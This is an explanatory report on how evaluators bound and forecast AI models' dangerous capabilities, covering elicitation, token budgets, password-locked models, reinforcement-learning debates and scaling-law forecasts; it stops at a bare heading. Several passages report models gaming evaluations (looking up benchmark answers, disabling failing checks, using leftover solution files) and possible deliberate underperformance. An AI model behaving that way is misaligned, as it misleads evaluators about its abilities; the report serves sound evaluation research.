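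This is a more realistic goal than proof, but the margin is reliable only if future gains resemble past ones. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% would have exceeded almost any limit based on gradual improvements. Forecasters can check their record, since only about one in 20 of their 95% limits should turn out too low. But that takes many models and years of follow-up, and developers have to make decisions in the meantime.

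Another approach is to test for something that the dangerous ability requires. If writing complex malware requires the ability to write a simple program, a model that can't write a simple program can't write the malware. Failing an easy test is also more informative than failing a hard one. Suppose a model capable of writing the malware would complete the simple task 90% of the time. It would then have only a one-in-1,000 chance of failing three independent attempts in a row, whereas it might often fail to write the malware itself.

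Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) explains that failing a test of a simple ability rules out a harder one only if the harder one requires it, and a model might find another route. For instance, a model that can't do arithmetic could use a calculator. Barnett and Thiergart think experts might be able to justify the assumption for human attackers, whose methods the experts understand, but they see no way to do so for a model acting on its own. The approach also works only while models fail the simple test. By late 2026, the leading models could write far more than a simple program, so this particular test no longer ruled anything out.

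Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety claims. For an existing model, the main assumptions are that evaluators have considered every serious threat, that a model able to do the dangerous tasks could also do the test tasks, and that the evaluators have brought out enough of the model's ability. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if the justifications were inadequate.

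A list of assumptions lets outsiders see where a claimed upper bound could fail, though it doesn't make a weak test stronger. Developers could start by reporting something much simpler: the exact number of harmful results and the exact number of trials. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate for which the developer gave both. Without both numbers, outsiders can't even calculate a limit like the 3% in the first example.

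## Experiments that draw out abilities ordinary tests miss

A model's failure on a test is stronger evidence that it lacks an ability when testers have tried hard to help it succeed. This effort, called elicitation, often reveals abilities that an ordinary test missed. Researchers have also hidden abilities in models to see which methods find them.

### From a set of tasks to a defensible score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model could do on 100 exercises in finding software flaws. The evaluator first decides which users the result should cover. A teenager with a chatbot subscription can try clever prompts, while a government that has stolen the model's weights can retrain it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes malicious users by their technical skill, their knowledge of the subject and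 the computing power they can get.

The evaluator then divides up the exercises, because choosing a prompt on the same exercises that produce the final score would reward luck. If 50 prompts all had a true success rate of 40%, and the evaluator tried each on 25 exercises, the luckiest would score about 60%. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, calls this reuse one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests exploring with two to five exercises, tuning on 70 to 80% of the full set and keeping the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. But the final set can be small, and a score of 50% on 24 exercises has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

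The evaluator can try almost anything on the tuning exercises. AISI's suggestions include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and having several copies of it criticise one another's answers. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a limited set of examples, can stop the model refusing and teach it to use its tools. The evaluator can also give the model more computing power per task until the score levels off or the budget runs out.

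A score doesn't show why a model failed, so evaluators also read the records of failed attempts. Some failures have little to do with ability. The scaffold may have cut off half the instructions, or the model may have refused, asked a non-existent colleague for help or given up with most of its budget unused. Evaluators call these failures spurious if a small fix would prevent them on almost any task. By contrast, a model that misunderstands how computers store data has a real weakness that may be hard to correct. Other cases fall in between. A model that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere.

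In the final test, the evaluator can fix a spurious failure and rerun the exercise, but must count real failures in the score. Some successes are also spurious. The international network warns that models may search online for a benchmark's answers, disable checks that their code fails, or find solution files left in the test environment. An evaluator could use corrections for spurious results to raise or lower the score, so outsiders need to know which runs the evaluator changed and why.

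Finally, the evaluator adds a margin for anything the team missed and for improvements others will discover later. A second team can check whether the margin is large enough by trying to beat the first team's score. If the second team gains 15 points in a few weeks, a margin of 5 points was too small.

### What a better setup is worth

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues measured improvements of this kind by the extra training they would replace. If a new scaffold raises a model's score as much as ten times the training computation would have, it counts as a tenfold increase. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as multiplying training computation by between five and twenty. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year, so gains of that size equal about 8 to 16 months of progress. The figure depends heavily on the task.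 A web browser, for example, helps a great deal with looking up facts but hardly at all with mental arithmetic.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzles resembling video games in which the player has to work out the rules. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled by the low scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's scores tripled in OpenAI's own setup, which let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condensed the record of the game when it became too long. In one game where no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol now completed all six.

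ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, now uses two setups. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard one carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, for $26,000, and 99.9% on the adapted one, for $19,000. In November, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes.

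Replacing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup added about 8 points, while changing the setup for GPT-6 Astra added 37. The better result also cost less, so spending more isn't the only way to improve elicitation.

Which score to use depends on the question. A common setup makes it easier to compare models from different companies. But as the international network points out, evaluators who test a model with a poorly suited prompt learn little about what it could do with a better one, and the same is true of scaffolds. The higher score is the relevant one for finding the limit of a model's capability, though a model that scores 100% has reached the test's limit, and its own may be higher.

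### How results rise with the computing budget

Evaluators usually measure the computing budget for a task in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that a curve describes an agent's ability better than a single score, because the score depends on how many tokens the agent can use. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is a lower bound on the agent's ability.

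Larger token budgets have a large effect on long tasks. AISI measured models' time horizons on a set of cybersecurity exercises, using a success rate of 80% instead of METR's 50%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

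A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. On AISI's exercises and METR's software tasks, the tokens an agent needed grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. If the budget were the only limit, making it 20 times as large should have extended the horizon about twentyfold. The horizon rose sevenfold, which suggests that the agents also failed some of the longer tasks for lack of ability.

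McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with much larger inference budgets than published evaluations typically use. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and a run counted as a success if any answer was right. The table shows the average gain from the extra budget.

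| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
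| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The typical budgets on the two software benchmarks were already close to the maximum, so the small gains there don't show that software agents benefit little from more computing power. HealthBench is better evidence of a plateau, since a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is the least certain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely from model to model.

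Part of the benefit came from letting models answer repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 9 points without feedback and 25 when software marked each answer right or wrong. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a medical or historical question can't provide that feedback, but a hacker gets it automatically by seeing whether an attempt to break into a computer works. The same budget may therefore help some users more than others.

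McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if, at its rate of improvement near the token limit, ten times as many tokens would add less than one point. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's shorter cybersecurity exercises were still improving at 50 million. An earlier AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, also found no plateau on long simulated attacks. Each time the budget was multiplied, progress rose by a similar amount. In the newer data, Claude Mythos Preview did level off on The Last Ones, after completing most of the steps on average. But McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple scaffold throughout, and a better one might have kept the curve rising.

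Newer models also make better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early as the budget grew, while most later models kept improving. An evaluator who tests every new model with last year's budget may therefore underestimate each one by more than the one before. AISI found that the upward trend in cybersecurity horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

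### Experiments with a known answer

Evaluators seldom learn which abilities they missed, because nobody has a complete list of a model's abilities to check against. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) addressed this by hiding a known ability in their models. The models showed the ability only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise performed like a much weaker model. The researchers tried to recover the ability without the password, then compared the result with the score the password produced.

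The experiments used open models with about 7 billion weights, from the DeepSeek and Mistral families. The four main tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining the fault in a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On the tasks that required long answers, fine-tuning on one good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because an answer such as "B" contains so little information.

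Fine-tuning on examples from one subject often restored performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password. An evaluator may therefore not need an example of every dangerous task. However, fine-tuning on a subject in which the researchers had hidden nothing did little to restore abilities in other subjects.

Poor examples worked much less well. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, as examples, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but never as well as they did with the password, however many examples were used. Anthropic had tested its Claude 3 models for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning them on examples from an earlier version of Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions of such tests. The problem would be worse for a superhuman ability, because no person could write a good enough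 example.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise a good answer, not examples of one. In one version, the model produced 640 answers, trained on the best 64 and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults. It worked badly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and so rarely found a correct solution to learn from.

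*The Elicitation Game*, published in 2025, compared more methods and included models whose hidden abilities were harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts were enough to recover them, but activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, was not. In programming, only fine-tuning recovered the abilities of the more resistant models. Outside evaluators can often prompt a model but not retrain it, so their failure to find a hidden ability is weaker evidence that none exists than the same result from someone who has tried fine-tuning.

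Hidden abilities in ordinary models may be harder to find than these. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained their models to perform the tasks well, then tested whether anyone could recover the ability, so it may have been unusually easy to bring out. Their experiments also cover only what the right prompt could have brought out, not what a model might gain from new tools or lengthy further training.

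### Whether training creates ability or makes it reliable

Greenblatt and colleagues knew the ability was there before they began fine-tuning. In normal training, it is hard to tell whether a model has learned something new or become more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. The debate over this is mostly about reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

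Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving both many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the "base" models, which hadn't had this training, caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

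Both results can be true. Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But the average chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 96% to 50%, because the trained model never solves B.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were just guessing. They read the solutions to the 25 hardest problems that one base model had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found sound reasoning for 24 of them. On a harder competition, the base model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. They concluded that this kind of training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one,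 did expand the range of problems it could solve.

Later results are mixed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-weight model's first-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its score with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. The drop fits the pattern but is equivalent to one problem in 30. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that both scores rose for a small model, from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. They argue that the base model already had the knowledge, since it could solve nearly everything. But the share of problems still unsolved after 256 attempts fell by more than 40%, which looks like an expansion by Yue and colleagues' standard.

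Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute this conclusion in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Training typically gives a model about eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's chance of success per attempt on that problem is probably around one in eight, so it would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't noticeably improve the 256-attempt score, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so reduce its chance on other problems. The total 256-attempt score could therefore fall even if training had produced real gains.

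To look for such gains, Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that a base model with 7 billion weights had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them during training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the 256-attempt score rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

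This shows that the 256-attempt score can rise, but not that the new solutions were previously impossible. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Training that raised the success rate to one in 50 would make the problem look newly solvable, even though the base model could have solved it with more attempts. Chen and colleagues also note that their result may not hold for larger models.

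A model also can't learn from successes it never has. In one common form of training, an attempt's effect depends on how far its reward is above or below the average for the same problem. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by finding problems near or beyond the model's limit and, in each round, showing it a stronger model's reasoning on 20 of them before reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the 256-attempt score was on average 9.8 points above the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because a stronger model helped, the gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

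The order of training may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that if a model had already studied correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning improved scores only for the first few attempts. If the model hadn't, scores improved with both one attempt and 32. Longer training can also produce large gains. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports an improvement of 54.8% on logic puzzles for a model with only 1.5 billion weights, though a higher score alone doesn't show whether the model could already solve the puzzles occasionally.

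Reinforcement learning often makes models more reliable without expanding what they can do given many attempts, but this isn't a fixed limit. The distinction also matters less if capability is defined as reliable success. A model that used to find a software flaw once in 1,000 attempts and now finds it nine times in ten is far more useful to an attacker, whether or not it has learned anything new. Evaluators should test the base model with many attempts as well as the finished one, because the finished model may have lost some rare solutions and further training might make the base model's occasional successes routine.

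### Bounding risk with a stand-in

Barnett and Thiergart's partial exception for misuse relies on evaluators who can get more out of a model than any attacker could. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when such a comparison works. The developer tests the model with a stand-in at least as capable as the unknown users, and treats the stand-in's best result as an upper limit on theirs.

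Suppose a developer worries that a terrorist acting alone will use its model to plan an attack. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors who try to get the same help from the model. The contractors probably outnumber the likely terrorists, and each is probably more skilled, so if they fail, the terrorists will probably fail too. Comparing the labour and skill of the two groups is much easier than considering every possible prompt. But the comparison gives only a probable limit on the help a terrorist could get, because one attacker may still stumble on an approach that the whole team missed.

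A test team cannot stand in for a model's users when the group of users is too large or keeps improving. No team can represent everyone who will work on a model after its developer publishes the weights, because those people can share discoveries for years. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve and restrict access if the results become worrying.

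Evaluators may also need to test a stand-in for the model, since requests in real use may bring out behaviour that no test prompt did. They can use a version without safety training, or fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. Redwood Research's argument for fine-tuning requires that whatever holds the model back in the test also appears during the fine-tuning, and that the fine-tuning penalises it. Refusals usually meet both requirements, because developers can include some dangerous tasks in the training. A model might also underperform deliberately, which would make its results misleadingly low.

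Sometimes there are too few tasks to meet the first requirement. If an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five, the training won't remove a weakness that affects only one of the test tasks. Training on tasks very similar to the test would solve that problem, but the model might then learn the ability from the training instead of revealing one it already had.

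The second requirement fails if people can't recognise or demonstrate the model's best work. Redwood Research expects this to become a serious problem only when models are well beyond human level, because a person can spend a week judging something an agent did in five minutes. But even a model that is worse than people overall may do better with methods that no person would use. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. Training such an agent to copy people could make it worse. Short training tasks might also fail to bring out an ability that depends on what a model learns over a month of work.

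Developers can test their stand-ins on locked models like those of Greenblatt and colleagues. But like Kaur's positive controls, this works only for abilities that someone has already observed.

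## Forecasting the next system from trends and smaller models

Elicitation requires a finished model, but developers want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. A scaling forecast first uses the amount of training computation to estimate how well the model will predict text, then converts that estimate into a success rate on tasks. The first step can work very well, but the second is much less reliable.

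### From computation to loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss measures how badly it does this. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The evaluator repeats this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave each a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.30.

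Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as training computation grows:

L = E + A·C^(−a)

Here L is the loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A developer trains several small models and finds the values of E, A and a that best fit their losses, then uses the formula to predict the loss of a larger model. The table shows an invented case in which E is 0.5 and a is 0.1.

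| Training operations | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.90 | |
| 10^25 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 10^26 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| 10^27 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Each tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss by less than the one before. If computation grew tenfold every year, the formula would therefore predict a smaller reduction each year.

OpenAI used a formula of this kind for GPT-4. According to the model's 2023 technical report, OpenAI accurately predicted its loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI trained the small models by the same method as the large one, which matters because a new method can change the formula's constants. Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, but they also cite cases in which simple ones break down.

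### A floor on loss

The constant E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. For example, even a reader who understands a novel very well can't be sure what the novelist will name the next character. E depends on the text, so it would be high for a list of random digits and close to zero for a multiplication table.

Small models can't locate E precisely. A curve with no floor can give the same loss as the invented curve above at both 10^24 and 10^26 operations. The two curves differ by only 0.005 at 10^25, which a developer could easily mistake for noise, by 0.013 at 10^27, and by 0.075 at 10^30. Both would give a reasonable forecast for the next model, even though only one has a floor.

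Even a precise value of E wouldn't tell us the limit of a model's ability, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens have little to do with hard problems. Suppose one token in a million is the key step in a proof, and a new model raises its probability from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by ln(90)/1,000,000, or 0.0000045. Nobody would notice that on a chart, although the model now usually finds a step it used to find rarely. A model's loss could therefore be very close to E while the model still has a lot to learn.

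Ability can also rise without any change in loss. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. A high loss also doesn't prove that a model is weak. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could be brilliant at everything else.

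### From loss to success at tasks

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

Scoring rules can produce this pattern. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its chance on each step rises from 50% to 70% to 90% over three generations, its chance of completing the task goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. A forecaster who recorded only completed tasks would see almost no progress before a jump, but one who measured each step would see steady progress and could predict the jump. Scoring rules don't explain every case, however, since Zhao and colleagues found separate groups of successes and failures in their training experiments even with a smoother measure.

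Multiple-choice tests cause a different problem, which Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues described in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and its most likely wrong answer 15%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the right answer 30% but that wrong answer 40%, so it gets the question wrong even though it is better at predicting the correct text. To forecast the score, a developer would have to predict the probability of each wrong answer as well as the right one, and the loss on correct text contains little information about the wrong answers' probabilities.

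In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues examined earlier results and found that task performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. A developer who reports one task that scaled smoothly has therefore shown that forecasts from smaller models can work, but not that they will work for the next task.

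In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its own models, measured on a fixed sample of its code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use loss to compare their models and to help set shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability (geometric mean) that a model gave the correct token was therefore about 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76.

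Nobody could have predicted from those percentages that new theorems would appear at 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative" capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, but has no formula for predicting which ones. Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

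The conversion from loss to ability also changes over time. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 with open weights, which anyone can download. A formula based on loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight models were improving overall. A conversion accurate in 2025 would therefore have underestimated the score of a typical model released a year later by about 7 points. Ivanov doubts that the exact figure applies to the leading companies' private models, but the GPT-4o and o3 comparison suggests that the conversion changes over time for those models too.

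### Fine-tuning small models to anticipate larger ones

Instead of using loss, a forecaster could look for early signs of the ability itself. But if small models all score no better than chance, their scores contain no trend to extend. Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They fine-tuned small models on examples of the task, which made the ability appear in models otherwise too weak to show it.

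Researchers found that fine-tuning on more examples made an ability appear in smaller models. They fitted a curve to the point at which performance began to rise sharply for each number of examples, then extended it back towards zero examples to estimate how good a model would have to be to show the ability without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on abilities that larger models already had, such as school mathematics, so they could check their predictions. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. That is useful but not very far ahead, since Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At their tenfold yearly rate for effective compute, a fourfold increase takes about seven months.

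The method also needs examples of the task and a way to mark the answers. A developer could use it to estimate when models will solve a known type of programming problem. But like elicitation by fine-tuning, it is much less useful for superhuman abilities.

### Time horizons and loss in 2026

Many forecasts extend a chart of ability against release date without accounting for computation. According to Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), METR's original analysis found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the doubling time was now about 3.6 months, and that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks.

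At the faster rate, the horizon grows tenfold each year, compared with just over threefold at the old rate. A horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 270 hours after a year at the new rate, but only 89 at the old one. The two forecasts are much closer for the next few months.

The trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss changed even more sharply. Loss hardly moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls headlines declaring scaling dead, and the disappointment over GPT-4.5 that seemed to confirm them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models and finds that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown,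 as in the invented table. For loss to speed up this much, effective compute would have to grow far faster than before, or better methods would have to change the curve itself.

The size of the change is uncertain. METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Newer models may train on more code, which would inflate their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov found that the open-weight results were similar whether the test text was code or web pages, which weakens this objection but doesn't rule it out.

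It is also unclear why the fall happened. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep section of the chart is mostly delayed progress, and progress should slow once OpenAI has used up that research. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, in which case the steep section might continue. The chart fits both accounts, though they imply very different losses for models in 2028.

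There is a similar disagreement about why Anthropic's progress has sped up. METR's assessment, as Mowshowitz summarises it, attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI doing AI research. But *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The same change in training may have sped up each company once, at different times. If so, Anthropic's new rate should stay roughly constant, whereas an acceleration driven by AI doing the research could continue.

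Epoch AI found no acceleration in 2024 on one measure, based on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused reinforcement learning on this set-up. That would fit the idea that the acceleration on other measures came from reinforcement learning. The result is also a reason not to apply the general trend to every task.

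The capability indices also don't match OpenAI's loss for 2026. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break corresponding to the sudden fall in loss, according to a METR research note described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The note offers the hypothesis that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Under this hypothesis, progress at using tokens can raise test scores while loss stays flat, and a fall in loss need not produce a matching jump in scores if that progress slows at the same time. A forecaster would then need at least two trends, and couldn't infer either from the amount of training computation.

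### Computation as a stand-in for ability

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, and would fall below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. Any fixed threshold therefore gradually stops covering abilities that it once covered.

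Anthropic's own figures suggest that this is already a practical problem. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, so a rule that applied only above that threshold would have missed them.

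Kaplan adds that public estimates of this computation have typically been too high. Outsiders who rely on them will credit too much of a model's ability to its size and too little to better methods. They may then wrongly expect a company with a limited supply of chips to fall behind.

Computation still matters a great deal. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test new methods as well as to train the final model. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October 2026 article in Decrypt, reports that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had been rising steadily and that Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more computing power and organisational investment, and saw no significant speed-up from AI doing its own research. The following month, however, The News International reported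 that the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Even the people who build an unusually good model can thus explain it in several ways, and a forecaster who doesn't know which explanation is right can't tell whether to expect another such model.

Algorithmic progress is hard to measure with small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10^19 operations per model. Better data had the same effect as 12 times the computation, and better methods the same effect as 3.7 times. If the two effects multiply, the total is about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year, far below the sixfold estimate.

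One likely reason for the difference is that some methods help only large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with a made-up example in which a new design saves 10% of the compute in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A developer that tested ideas only on small models could therefore reject the one that would most improve a large model. Patel and Han also studied only pretraining and publicly known methods, while the sixfold estimate covers everything that improved the leading models.

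### How far ahead a trend can reach

A trend is most useful for forecasting the next model in a series, provided that the developer's methods don't change much and the forecast concerns tasks like those used to measure the trend. A developer could reasonably expect the next model's horizon to be longer than 27 hours and prepare for it to double within a few months. It should also allow for a larger jump, because the trend has sped up before. In simulations, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could reliably detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months of its start, which is quick but gives no advance warning.

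Moving from test tasks to real work adds another error. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Differences between the tasks explain some of this gap, since a company's own projects are messier than METR's tasks and may be harder for other reasons. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied, so even the growth rate on a test may not carry over to ordinary work.

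A trend is almost no help in predicting where progress will stop, because growth towards a distant limit looks like growth without one. Suppose time horizons have grown tenfold a year from one hour to 27. On an S-shaped curve with the same start and early growth rate but a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the horizon would now be about 26 hours, and METR's confidence intervals are far too wide to detect that difference. A year later, the horizon would be 213 hours with the ceiling and 270 without it, which would still be hard to tell apart. The ceiling would be obvious only after two years, when the horizon would be 730 hours instead of 2,700 and already most of the way to the ceiling.

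Theory doesn't settle the question either. Genewein and colleagues write that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in ability, exponential growth or anything in between, and that AI's contribution to its own development could in principle make growth faster still. They expect growth in any finite system to slow eventually but don't know when. To predict a ceiling, a forecaster would need something other than the trend, such as a known physical limit on the task or a proof about the best possible performance.

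## Expert judgement and developers' capability decisions

Neither tests nor trends can establish a firm upper limit on a new model's abilities, but its developer still has to choose safeguards before releasing it. The developer's safety policy describes a capability threshold in words, such as being able to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Staff choose tests that a model with that ability should pass, decide which scores would worry them, and run the tests. They then consider the scores alongside everything else they know about the model, and senior managers make the decision.

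A developer that has "ruled out" an ability is confident that the model lacks it, while one that "could not rule out" the ability may still think the model probably lacks it. For example, if evaluators see a 20% chance that a model is above a threshold, a cautious policy would still require the stronger safeguards.

### Claude Opus 4 and the criticism of 2025

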